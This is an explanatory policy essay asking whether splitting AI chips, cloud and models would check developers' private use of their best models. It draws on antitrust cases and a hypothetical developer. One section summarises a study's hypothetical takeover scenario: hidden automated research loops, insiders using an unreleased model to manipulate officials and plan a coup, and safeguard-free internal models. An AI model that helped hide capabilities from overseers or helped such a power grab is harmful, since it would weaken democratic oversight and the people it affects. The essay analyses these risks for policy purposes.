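# Private use of frontier AI models by their developers, and what structural separation of chips, cloud and models leaves untouched

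## What structural separation divides, and what internal deployment is

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time, usually sell access to them. They can also use their best models for their own research, business planning or lobbying, for months before release or without ever releasing them. This is usually called internal deployment.

Structural separation is a rule that forbids one company to own or control businesses in two or more named layers of an industry. Congress applied it to American railroads in 1906. Some scholars and campaigners now want to apply it to the companies that combine AI chips, cloud computing and AI models. Such a rule governs what a company may own and, through that, how it deals with customers and competitors. It is much less clear whether the rule would also limit what a company does with a model it keeps to itself.

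### The AI stack and where a rule could cut it

The industry calls the supply chain behind an AI product the AI stack. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), divides it into four layers. The bottom layer is hardware, the processors that do the computation, and a few firms dominate it. Next is cloud computing, the servers and networks that developers rent, where Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure lead. The model layer contains the trained models, their training data and the channels through which outsiders access the models. The top layer is applications, the products people use. At the time of the article, ChatGPT was an application that drew on a model, GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

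Some developers put a model on a public hub, where anyone can download and modify it. Others keep the model on servers they control and let outside software send it requests through an application programming interface, or API. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through an API, so if the developer never opens one, only the developer can use the model.

A separation rule could divide this stack in several places. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, a policy page from a research group critical of large technology companies, lists variants of such a rule. Two name foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The examples in the right-hand column below illustrate how each variant would work if a legislature wrote it plainly.

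| Boundary | What a rule could forbid | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and models | A chip designer investing in AI developers | Nvidia could sell processors to a developer but hold no stake in it |
| Cloud and models | A cloud company taking part in the market for foundation models | Amazon could keep its cloud business or its Nova models |
| Cloud and the rest of the company | A large technology company keeping its cloud arm at all | Microsoft would have to sell Azure or spin it off |
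| Models and applications | A foundation model company entering other AI markets | The owner of GPT-4 could not also run ChatGPT |
| Energy, data centres and technology companies | A large technology company owning energy companies or data centres | The company would have to rent the buildings in which its models run |

These proposals are sketches, and AI Now Institute neither sets a size threshold nor defines the firms they would cover. They also mix rules that bar a company from taking part in a market with rules that bar it from owning an asset, and much of the disagreement over private use depends on details like this. For example, a developer might build a data centre purely to run its own models. Economists call this self-supply, making something for one's own use instead of buying or selling it. Because the developer sells no cloud services, a ban on being in the cloud and model markets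 at once would probably not apply to it, while a ban on owning data centres would.

Narechania and Sitaraman put most emphasis on separating the cloud from the layers above it. They would treat computing capacity as a utility, like electricity, that the provider sells for all kinds of uses and has no reason to steer towards a business of its own. They are less sure about separating chips from the cloud. They suggest keeping the two together, and separating both from the layers above, if regulators decide that designing them together makes for a better service.

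### The harms, and why separation needs a companion rule

The case for separation starts from a conflict of interest. Suppose a cloud company develops models and also rents scarce processors to rival developers. It can serve its own model team first or charge that team less (self-preferencing), or it can refuse to serve a rival at all (refusal of access). It can also use its strength in the cloud to win customers for its models, for instance by selling the two as a bundle, which competition lawyers call leverage from one layer to the next. All of these are market conduct, meaning what a firm does to its buyers, suppliers and competitors.

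The railroad precedent addressed the same conflict. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying commodities from companies in which they held a stake, with an exception for one commodity. Congress wanted railroads to serve every shipper equally, and a railroad that carried no goods of its own would have no shipper to favour. Narechania and Sitaraman think the main advantage of such a rule is that it is easy to administer. Regulators only have to check whether a company is in the forbidden line of business and don't have to monitor how it schedules its trains.

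Refusal of access is harder to deal with through separation. A cloud provider that owns no models can still pick its customers, or set a price that some of them cannot pay. The two professors therefore pair separation with what they call nondiscrimination and equal-access rules, or neutrality rules for short, which require a provider to serve all customers, including competitors, on equal terms. These rules have to cover price as well as access, since a provider could otherwise accept every customer but charge an unwelcome one ten times the going rate. Regulators of older utilities handled this by making firms publish their prices and forbidding them to charge anything else.

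Neutrality rules can also replace separation. A company may then own both the cloud and the models if it treats outside developers as it treats its own team. Narechania and Sitaraman regard this as second best because regulators would have to audit daily practice or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman would still consider neutrality duties at several points in the stack, including chip supply while chips stay scarce, cloud services, commercial stores of data, and foundation models and their APIs.

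They want more than fair dealing between firms. They argue that concentration in AI gives a few companies outsized influence over what people read and hear, and that the wealth it brings turns into political influence. They also credit separation with limiting the concentration of economic power itself. So it is reasonable to ask whether separation would limit a company's power in general, even though it acts on ownership and trade.

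### Where the remedy stands in late 2026

In Congress, the idea is now part of a written framework. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), published on 1 October, includes structural separation in a plan that would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Chartered companies would also have to stay out of search and social media, and the framework would prohibit cross-shareholdings, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals.

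On its face this is the stricter kind of rule, which concerns who owns assets, and it might reach a developer's private data centre. That is uncertain because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the framework doesn't define "AI company" or spell out what differently organised firms would have to give up. On 28 November the outlet still described the National AI Charter Act as a framework, not an introduced bill. In 2021 Jayapal introduced a similar measure, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that put them in a conflict of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but it never became law.

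Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, supports the new framework. In *Slippery slop*, a newspaper essay from autumn 2026, she urges lawmakers to consider breaking up AI companies that control a critical technology along with its inputs and distribution.

American courts have been much less willing to order break-ups. Google lost two monopolisation cases, one over search and one over advertising technology, and in both the judge declined to split the company. These cases are the best recent evidence of what it takes to get a court to order the separation of a large technology company, though neither was about AI chips, clouds or models.

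In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements. The government asked him to order the sale of the Chrome browser, and of the Android operating system if other remedies failed. Mehta refused both requests in September 2025. He found that the Justice Department had not shown a significant causal connection between Chrome and the search monopoly, as National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains.

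The advertising case looked more promising for the government, because it concerned a stack. Google owned both the software that publishers use to manage their advertising space (DFP) and the exchange that auctions it (AdX). In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema held that Google had unlawfully tied the two together and had unlawfully acquired and maintained its monopolies. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, but in September 2026 she refused. She applied the same causal test, which comes from the 2001 appeal that overturned the order to break up Microsoft. She concluded that lawful causes, such as investment and acquisitions that regulators had cleared, had contributed substantially to Google's position.

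She also had practical reasons. The government had not produced a viable buyer for the exchange, which is entangled with more than 100 million lines of code, and comparable migrations had taken five to eight years. Google could implement conduct rules within 15 months. Her order therefore imposes what the AI debate calls neutrality, instead of the separation the government asked for. It forbids the tie, requires Google to connect its exchange to rival tools on equal terms, and installs a monitor for six years.

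Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that Judge Brinkema played down evidence that Google came up with a new tactic each time it retired an old one. Montoya also notes that Brinkema treated AI's potential to disrupt the advertising market as a reason against a sale. According to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, the European Commission had held that only divesting part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

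None of this is final. The parties were still working through the final judgment in the advertising case in mid-November, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, and Google has said it will appeal the finding against its publisher tool, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. The federal appeals court in Washington will hear the search case in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026). Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal agencies have so far failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

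This should count less against separating the AI stack than the score suggests, at least if Congress does the separating. A court must find a violation and connect it to the monopoly closely enough to justify a sale, whereas the Hepburn Act did not depend on proof that any particular railroad had broken the law. But Brinkema's practical evidence would still matter in Congress, since a cloud business that has grown up together with a model business may be just as hard to pull apart. Conduct rules have problems too. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that nearly a year after Mehta's final order in the search case, the judge was complaining in open court about how long the fixes were taking. That fits the professors' warning that neutrality is hard to administer.

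### Internal deployment

Everything so far concerns companies that sell to one another, but internal deployment needs no sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". "Exclusively" is a little narrow for questions about power, because a developer may sell a restricted version of a model while its own staff use an unrestricted one. A more useful definition covers any use a developer makes of its own model inside the company, whether or not that model ever goes on sale.

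In principle, a spam filter on the company mail server would count as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues consider only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities. They describe three features that tend to distinguish the internal use of these systems: weaker safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

Before a developer releases a model, it usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it may restrict abilities such as running code or browsing the internet. It can skip these safeguards when the model is used only inside the company. Researchers at AI companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues expect some pressure to skip safeguards internally, since they often reduce capability and a company has less reputation at stake when its only users are its own employees.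 Companies may also test internal models less, and could discover what a model can do, good or bad, by using it at work.

An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's copy would have. It could read the company's code base, including its confidential algorithms, and write the code that trains its successor, perhaps merging that code without a human engineer checking it. But Stix and colleagues call their account of safeguards speculative, and in April 2025 they found no public evidence about which permissions internal systems had. A developer could also guard an internal model more closely than a public one, so weaker safeguards are best read as a tendency that outsiders have trouble checking.

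Privileged access means that insiders can use the system and everyone else cannot. The insiders may be people, and they may also be other AI systems running in the company. At the extreme this becomes exclusive access, where only one firm, or a handful of people within it, can use a given capability at all. How much that is worth depends on the private lead, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model that outsiders can use. If outsiders can buy something nearly as good, exclusive access to the internal model is not worth much. (How far unreleased models really run ahead, and for how long, is a question of measurement that needs its own treatment.)

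Privileged application means that a company uses the model for its own most valuable work. For an AI developer, that work is likely to be AI research, and using AI systems to build better ones is called AI research automation. Stix and colleagues reason that AI researchers are the company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so using a model that could replace them might be worth more to the company than selling access to it. They add that a company might also withhold a model to keep competitors from using it. Safe Superintelligence, whose only declared product is a safe superintelligence, is the clearest example of a developer whose intermediate models may never reach customers.

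Three uses come up often in arguments about power, and each has a fairly mundane version. In research, an engineer asks the model to write code and checks the result. By 2024 Google was producing more than a quarter of its new code with AI. In strategy, an executive talks a decision through with the model before taking it to colleagues, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has described doing. Stix and colleagues cite both the Google and Microsoft examples. For influence, a developer's policy team might ask the model to draft a separate letter to each member of a legislative committee, with arguments fitted to that member's voting record and district. A company can do all three without selling a model or buying a competitor.

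### Market power and decisive advantage

The worry about private use is that a company with a sufficiently better model than anyone else has could gain unusual power by using it for ordinary office work. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could accumulate power undetected, to the point of disrupting democratic institutions. The strongest version of this outcome is a decisive advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could prevail over rivals and public institutions even if they resisted. This differs in kind from the market power that competition law deals with, which is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals in some market. Public authorities can still order a firm with market power to stop.

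Two federal judges found that Google held illegal monopolies. It remains one of the richest companies in the world, but it still has to argue its case in court, open its systems to competitors and accept a monitor it did not choose. An AI developer with a decisive advantage could refuse to do any of these things.

Suppose Congress passed a separation rule, and a leading developer that owned neither chips nor a cloud business kept its best model for its own use. Could private use still give that company a decisive advantage, and would the rule do anything to prevent that?

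## The case that private use escapes separation

The argument that such a rule would leave private use untouched has four premises and hardly depends on what AI can do.

1. A developer's best model exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it, and the developer can keep it there.
2. A developer that uses its own model is supplying itself. It isn't selling the model to anyone, and it isn't cutting off a competitor who used to buy it.
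3. Separation rules restrict which businesses a company may own, and the neutrality rules that go with them restrict how it treats other businesses.
4. Private use can make the company more capable, most obviously by speeding up its research.

It follows that a company can become more capable without doing anything a separation rule forbids.

The first premise is almost trivially true, since someone inside the company has to run a model before anyone can sell it. How long the private period lasts matters more, and there is little public evidence on that. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker's voice, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared.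 These examples are old for the field, and OpenAI seems to have held Voice Engine back out of caution. Developers can evidently keep a model private for a year or more, but we can't tell from these cases whether they would do it to get ahead.

Stix and colleagues think AI developers might keep their best models for their own use, and they imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. If a company believed that whoever first builds AI smarter than humans will win most of the market, it might sell nothing until it had a model that competitors couldn't match.

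The second premise holds for the model but not for the processors needed to run it. Thousands of copies of a model working on research use a great many processors, and a developer without its own data centre has to rent them, so its private use involves a supplier even when there is no customer. This premise is probably the weakest point in the argument that private use escapes separation.

The third premise depends on how a legislature writes the rule. Narechania and Sitaraman define separation as a limit on the lines of business a company can engage in, which is broader than a limit on what it can own. Still, a company's use of its own product isn't normally a separate line of business. The Hepburn Act explicitly let a railroad carry goods it needed to run the railroad, such as coal from its own mine for its own engines. A railroad that burned its own coal did other shippers no obvious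 harm.

The argument doesn't establish that separation would have no effect on private use, because a law can leave an activity legal and still make it slower or more expensive, as fuel taxes do with driving. It also concerns capability, and a company could have a lot of capability without having much power over anyone.

### From private capability to power

Stix and colleagues describe how one might turn into the other. Their scenario starts with a loop of automated AI research, in which each model helps build its successor, which takes over the work as soon as it is ready.

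Stix and colleagues illustrate the pace with a calculation. If algorithms currently improve threefold a year, a developer needs a third of the computation to reach the same performance a year later. If an internal model raised this to ninefold, the company would get a normal year's improvement in six months, because the square root of nine is three. Competitors that started level and continued at the old pace would then be six months behind. Stix and colleagues describe the change from threefold to ninefold as tripling the rate of progress, but on a logarithmic scale, the natural one for exponential growth, the rate doubles, which is why a year's improvement takes six months and not four. The figures are assumptions, and growth models differ on whether such a loop would keep going.

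The next step in the argument is that nobody outside the company notices. Outsiders can often tell that a large AI project is under way from the chips and electricity it uses. But Stix and colleagues think the gains in this loop could come almost entirely from better software, in which case the company would not need a conspicuous building programme. Outsiders can also follow a released model's progress by using it, but they could not use a model the company kept private. They might therefore get no warning of a very large jump in capability.

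The company then staffs itself with copies of the model, which work around the clock. Stix and colleagues suggest that a few companies of this kind could beat human-run businesses in almost any industry they chose to enter, and expect the usual checks on corporate power to weaken at the same time. Regulators investigate at human speed, and organised labour has little leverage over a company that employs few people and can train its AI systems not to strike.

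From here the scenario could go two ways. In one, power shifts without anyone planning to seize it. The company's systems become better than human experts at intelligence analysis or cyber operations, governments come to rely on them for strategic work, and officials get into the habit of asking an unreleased model for advice. Elected institutions gradually stop making the important decisions.

In the other version, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may begin with ordinary business aims and drift. They use the model to write persuasive material, to find the psychological weak points of people whose cooperation they need, and to plan operations that would once have required many accomplices and left a paper trail. Eventually they attempt a coup, perhaps by hacking automated military systems or by developing weapons in secret.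 (Stix and colleagues draw these methods from work on AI-enabled coups by the research organisation Forethought.)

The whole scenario is hypothetical, and some of its steps are more private than others. The research loop and the concealment involve no outsider except whoever supplies the computing. But a company that is beating others across many industries is selling things in those industries. A government that depends on a model is a user of it, presumably under a contract. The coup is easiest if the armed forces have already built AI deep into their systems, and somebody must have supplied that AI. Rules about what a company may sell, and to whom, could apply to several of these later steps. The argument that private use escapes separation is therefore strongest for the months when a company is building its lead and has not yet used it. Rules on sales may help little, though, if the lead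 is already decisive by the time the company starts dealing with outsiders.

### A developer with no chips and no cloud

To test the rules, suppose a developer called Ashdown belongs to its founders and a few pension funds. No chip or cloud company holds shares in it, and it holds none in them. It rents computing from two cloud providers and sells access to last year's model through an API. In January it finishes a much better model, which it keeps in-house until July.

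During those six months, Ashdown's engineers use the new model to write training code and run experiments. Its managers use it to plan prices and choose markets to enter, and its policy staff use it to draft letters to legislators. The table shows how four rules, worded as a legislature might plausibly write them, would apply to these uses.

| Rule | Research | Strategy | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
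| Ownership ban: no company may own more than one of chips, cloud and models | Does not apply, because Ashdown owns only a model business | Does not apply to planning, but would block a plan to buy a cloud company | Does not apply |
| Application ban: no model company may enter other AI markets | Does not apply while the work only improves Ashdown's models; applies if Ashdown sells a research assistant as a separate product | Does not apply to planning; applies if Ashdown then launches, say, an AI tutoring service | Does not apply to Ashdown's own lobbying; applies if Ashdown sells a lobbying tool |
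| Neutrality rule: a model company must serve all customers on equal terms | Probably does not apply, because no customer can buy the new model | Probably does not apply, unless Ashdown gives a favoured customer early access | Probably does not apply |
| Merger review: regulators may block acquisitions that harm competition | Does not apply unless Ashdown buys another company | Applies to any acquisition the model recommends, just as if a consultant had recommended it | Does not apply |

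The ownership ban does not limit private use by Ashdown, which is already the kind of company the ban is meant to produce. A stricter ban wouldn't help, because even a ban on owning data centres would not affect a company that rents them.

The application ban does more, because it would stop Ashdown from turning its six months of private work into a series of new AI products, which is one of the more obvious ways to make money from a private lead. So the claim that separation cannot restrict private use is strictly true only of pure ownership rules. A rule about lines of business restricts some private use, at the point where the company sells the result.

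The AI Now Institute proposes keeping foundation model companies out of other markets "related to AI". What this ban would cover depends on which markets count as related. An AI tutoring service clearly falls within it. But suppose Ashdown uses its model to design a drug, or to trade shares on its own account. Neither the drug nor the shares contain AI, so the ban may well not apply, even though Ashdown made the money with a model nobody else had. A legislature could avoid this by barring model companies from every other line of business, leaving Ashdown able to sell only access to models. Ashdown could still use the new model for research, planning and lobbying, the uses that matter most in the power-concentration scenario.

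Neutrality rules come closer to covering private use, because Narechania and Sitaraman would require a company to treat outside businesses as it treats its own. Ashdown would arguably be in breach if it had an application business running on the new model while outside application makers had to use the old one. But its researchers, managers and lobbyists aren't a business competing with Ashdown's customers. Narechania and Sitaraman want neutrality for foundation models so that application developers can build new products on them, and when they extend the idea to stores of data, they mention open-source and commercially available ones. It would be a stretch to read either proposal as covering a model that the company has never offered to anyone.

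A legislature could go further and require a developer to offer outsiders any model that it uses itself. That really would end exclusive access. It would also force developers to release models they had held back because they thought them dangerous, which few people worried about powerful AI would want. (A duty on cloud or chip companies to give rival developers equal inputs is a different idea, because it would affect what Ashdown's competitors can build.)

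Some of the stricter proposals would not cover Ashdown simply because they are aimed at other companies. The AI Now Institute wants hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud networks, to face bright-line rules against self-preferencing and tougher scrutiny of mergers and partnerships. Ashdown isn't a hyperscaler, so the scrutiny of partnerships would affect it only if it made a deal with one, such as an exclusive supply agreement.

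One proposal in Narechania and Sitaraman would apply to Ashdown directly. They raise the possibility of licensing everyone who uses AI at the cloud or model layer, to stop bad actors. Ashdown is a cloud customer, so it would need a licence, which could set conditions on what the company does internally. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that compliance costs could keep new companies out of the market. But the licence would be a permit to use computing power, and a regulator could require one whether or not anyone had separated the stack.

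### What existing antitrust law would do

Of the four rules in the table, only merger review is already law, under the Clayton Act. Since Ashdown isn't buying anyone, its competitors would have to rely mainly on an older antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to. Four judgments suggest that neither section would be very relevant to a model that a company keeps to itself.

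A Section 1 violation requires more than one party. In *Copperweld* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a steel tubing company and its wholly owned subsidiary, which had tried to keep a new competitor from getting equipment, finance and customers. A jury found that parent and subsidiary had conspired, and the damages came to about $7.5 million after trebling. The Court reversed the judgment because it regarded the two as a single enterprise. It also said that officers or employees of one firm can't form a conspiracy under Section 1. If everyone at Ashdown agrees to keep the new model secret and use it to overtake the competition, that doesn't count as an agreement under the statute.

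The Court's reasoning fits AI less well than its rule does. It said that the law is stricter about agreements between firms because they suddenly combine economic power that had served separate interests. Coordination inside a firm normally adds no new power. But if a developer could put a million AI researchers to work in a week, its economic power would grow as suddenly as in any merger, without another firm joining it. The Court admitted that its reading leaves a gap, since one firm may do as much damage as two conspirators. It thought Congress had left the gap on purpose, because having judges review whether everything a firm did was reasonable would discourage it from competing hard.

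This leaves Section 2. In *Grinnell* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a company monopolises if it has monopoly power in a relevant market and acquired or maintained that power wilfully, rather than growing through a superior product, business acumen or historical accident. A plaintiff would struggle to prove either element. It is hard to define a market for a model that nobody can buy, although Ashdown might have monopoly power over the older models it sells. And if Ashdown is ahead because it trained a better model, that looks very much like a superior product.

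This distinction did not help Grinnell itself. Its affiliates had 87 per cent of the national market for insurer-accredited burglar and fire alarm monitoring. They had gained that share by dividing up territories, cutting prices where they faced competition, and acquiring about thirty other companies. The Court held that Grinnell had to give up the affiliates. The exception for superior products would not help a developer that had gained its lead through acquisitions either.

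The case most like Ashdown's is *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979), in which a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, had to decide whether a dominant company may keep an innovation secret until it suits the company to reveal it. Kodak dominated both film and cameras. In March 1972, it launched a pocket camera, the 110, together with a new film available in no other format. Some employees had wanted to warn the rest of the industry, but the chief executive decided against it, apparently because he thought Kodak would gain more by being first. No competitor shipped a 110 camera until around Christmas, and Kodak sold nearly three million that year.

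Berkey, which owned a rival camera maker, argued that Kodak should have given competitors enough notice to have their own versions ready at launch. A jury awarded it $15.25 million, before trebling, for lost camera sales, but the Second Circuit reversed that award. The Justice Department's *Kodak and Section 2 of the Sherman Act Timeline* summarises the result as no obligation to disclose new products to a competitor in advance. The court also accepted that one department of an integrated company may benefit from its association with another that has a monopoly. Ashdown's researchers benefit from its model in much the same way.

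The Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* makes it very difficult for a competitor to argue that Ashdown has to share the model now that it exists. A telecommunications statute required Verizon to open its local telephone network to competitors, and a customer of one of them claimed that Verizon was filling competitors' orders badly to drive their customers away. The Court held that this did not violate Section 2. It treated the duty to deal with competitors as a narrow exception to a general freedom to refuse, and it distinguished older cases in which the defendant had refused to sell a competitor something it was already selling to others. Verizon had never marketed the services in question to the public, just as Ashdown has never marketed its new model. Verizon still had to comply with the telecommunications statute, however, because Congress can create a duty to share where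 antitrust law has none.

Private use remains subject to antitrust law under these judgments. *Copperweld* notes that acquisitions are still covered by the Clayton Act and the conduct of a single firm by Section 2. A company that is close to monopolising a market by exclusionary means can't defend itself by saying it planned the campaign with an internal model. *Berkey* went further and held that a company may not use a monopoly in one market to gain an advantage in another, even without attempting to monopolise the second. That would have been useful against Ashdown's tutoring service, but *Trinko* rejected the theory. A plaintiff now has to show a dangerous probability that the company will monopolise the second market too.

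Secrecy is also more open to antitrust challenge when two firms agree to it. The appeals court found that a clause forbidding disclosure in a Kodak joint development project violated Section 1. The U.S. Supreme Court let that finding stand by declining to hear the case, though a dissenting justice found it difficult to fathom that a competition statute could require one competitor to tell another about a product before launch.

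This gives separation an indirect effect. If the chip, cloud and model divisions of one company decide together to keep a model secret, their decision does not count as an agreement under *Copperweld*. If a legislature splits them into three companies, they have to sign contracts to achieve the same thing, and Section 1 applies to contracts. It would still not apply to what Ashdown's own staff decide among themselves.

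### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest real companies to Ashdown. Both started as model developers rather than as divisions of a chip or cloud company, and both have had capable models that outsiders couldn't use. Anthropic had one in 2022, and OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for half a year even though it ran its models in Microsoft's cloud on Nvidia's chips. A developer evidently doesn't need to own the chips or the cloud to have a private model, which is some evidence for the argument.

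It is only a partial test, because OpenAI and Anthropic are far from independent. After Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27 per cent, and OpenAI had committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google also held a stake. That month, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI processors. The companies that supply their computing are therefore also among their owners, and Google and Amazon sell competing models.

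Both developers also plan to supply more of their own infrastructure. In October 2025, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of processors designed by OpenAI. A month later, Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on data centres built for its own use. A ban on owning data centres might stop Anthropic's plan if it covered developers as well as the large technology companies. An ownership ban's effect on OpenAI's plan depends on whether a company that designs chips only for itself is in the chip business.

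This history makes it hard to know whether Ashdown could exist. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with money and computing from cloud companies, and a developer without such backers might not be able to train a frontier model, let alone go six months without selling it. The argument depends on a developer being able to do both, because otherwise separation would limit private use by making it unaffordable.

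Separation could also narrow access to unreleased models. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If those rights cover models that OpenAI hasn't released, Microsoft can use them too. A rule that made Microsoft sell its stake and give up those rights would make OpenAI more independent, but it could also leave fewer companies with access to OpenAI's best model.

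## The case that separation would still restrain private use

A company that keeps a model to itself still needs staff, processors to run it on, and money to pay for them. Supporters of separation can reply that their rule changes how the company gets the processors and the money. A developer that has lost its cloud division has to rent computing from a firm that sets its own price and has no stake in the developer's success. It also can no longer draw on a parent's cloud or advertising profits. Separation therefore reduces how much private use the developer can afford, even though it doesn't restrict what the developer does with the model.

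Supporters of separation have made parts of this argument. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a plan for federal legislation with a draft bill attached, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet subsidise the cloud costs of their other businesses. The plan also adopts six reasons for separation from Khan's academic work, including stopping a company from using profits from a market it dominates to extend that dominance, and preventing excessive concentration of power. The claim that more expensive computing would reduce private use is an inference, and parts of Ramzanali's bill count against it.

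### Money and computing

Some evidence suggests that developers with ties to a cloud company get better terms than others. Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found the largest cloud companies gave preferential prices to business partners, especially AI developers they had invested in. One of them moved a startup further back in the queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. This evidence doesn't show how large the advantage is.

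The potential subsidy is large. In Ramzanali's 2025 figures, Amazon's cloud business brought in about 60 per cent of the company's operating income, and *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a later essay by Ramzanali, puts it at 66 per cent of profits. If a legislature made Amazon sell the cloud business, Amazon's model team would lose access to most of that money.

How much of a subsidy disappears depends on which businesses the legislature separates. Ramzanali would have Google sell its cloud business. That would leave the Gemini models with the search engine, so search advertising could still fund private research. Jayapal's framework would be stricter here because it would bar chartered AI companies from search.

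Ramzanali's bill would also restrict investment. It treats a 25 per cent share of a company's stock or profits as control, so Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 per cent in OpenAI would be illegal. Smaller stakes would also be illegal if they gave the investor competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy. But a cloud company could apparently still fund a developer in return for a passive stake of, say, 20 per cent.

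Separation matters less for staffing. The bill would stop anyone from working for the cloud company and the model company at the same time, so a developer could no longer borrow its former parent's data-centre engineers, though it could still hire them.

Separation would also affect funding, which is a less direct effect but may matter more. A division of a large company can privately ask its parent for another year of funding. An independent developer has to persuade outside investors, who usually want revenue, and it can't earn revenue from a model it doesn't sell. When Ramzanali wrote the later essay, OpenAI expected revenue at a rate of $20 billion a year and had no profits in sight. A company in that position would find it hard to stop selling. But some investors are willing to wait for revenue, and Safe Superintelligence has raised money without offering a product.

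### How long a delay dearer computing causes

Suppose a developer used to get computing at cost from an in-house cloud, and now buys it from a supplier whose margin makes it 30 per cent more expensive. The same budget then buys about 23 per cent less computing, since 1/1.3 is about 0.77.

Developers use more computation each year to train their best models, so we can express a rise in the price of computing as a delay. A developer that can buy less computing reaches each level of training computation later. If training computation grows by a factor of *g* each year and the price of computing rises by a factor of *c*, the delay is ln *c* / ln *g* years. Frontier developers increased their training computation roughly fivefold a year in the early 2020s. At that rate, a 30 per cent price rise causes a delay of ln 1.3 / ln 5 = 0.16 years, or about two months.

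Losing a rich parent company might halve a developer's budget, which would have the same effect as doubling the price. The table shows both changes and includes slower growth rates, because a given handicap lasts longer when everyone is growing more slowly.

| Change | Computing the developer can buy | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at threefold growth | Delay at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
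| Computing 30 per cent dearer | 77 per cent | 2.0 months | 2.9 months | 4.5 months |
| Budget halved | 50 per cent | 5.2 months | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| Both | 38 per cent | 7.1 months | 10.4 months | 16.5 months |

With these numbers, losing the subsidy therefore matters much more than paying the margin, though the 30 per cent and the halved budget are both assumptions. Ramzanali reports that the big cloud companies' profit margins are well above what regulators would expect in a competitive market, so the supplier's margin is unlikely to be trivial.

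Better algorithms shorten the delay, since they also help a developer catch up. If algorithms improve threefold a year on top of fivefold growth in computation, effective computation grows fifteenfold a year, and the delay falls from two months to a little over one.

The margin may also matter less than it seems. When processors are scarce, every one that Amazon's researchers use is one that Amazon can't rent out, so the company gives up the full market price, including the margin. A separated developer pays the same price in cash. Separation changes the real cost mainly when the cloud has idle processors or holds back supply to keep prices high. It also changes the cost if managers care more about winning in AI than about lost rental income, which seems quite likely at the moment.

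A more serious problem is that delaying everyone does not reduce the private lead. If the best internal model and the best model on sale both arrive two months late, the gap between them is the same. Separation narrows the lead only if it slows the leader more than everyone else. It would probably do that to Google, which now has its own chips, cloud and advertising business, but probably not to Ashdown, the hypothetical independent developer, which already pays a supplier's margin and has no parent company to be separated from.

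Ashdown might even gain from separation. Supporters expect cloud companies to stop favouring their affiliates and to compete harder, which would make computing cheaper for outsiders. But Ramzanali's neutrality rule would ban discounts for volume and committed spending. Frontier developers are among the largest customers, so they could pay more even if the average price fell. I don't think anyone could predict the net effect on Ashdown with much confidence.

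### What a cloud landlord can see and refuse

Dependence on an outside supplier might also restrain Ashdown, if the supplier knows what Ashdown is doing and can refuse to help.

A cloud company assigns a large tenant's processors, so it knows their type, how many the tenant has and for how long. It can also meter their electricity and measure how much data they send to each other and out of the building. A tenant that runs 20,000 processors for 90 days uses 43.2 million chip-hours, too many for the cloud company to overlook.

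A cloud provider normally doesn't know what its customers are computing. Customers can encrypt their data, and contracts usually limit what the provider may look at. But the provider can guess from the pattern of use. Processors that are training a model tend to run close to full capacity for weeks and exchange data constantly. A model that serves the public is busier when its users are awake, and it sends answers to addresses all over the internet. So if thousands of processors are running a model whose answers never leave the developer's own network, the developer may well be using it privately.

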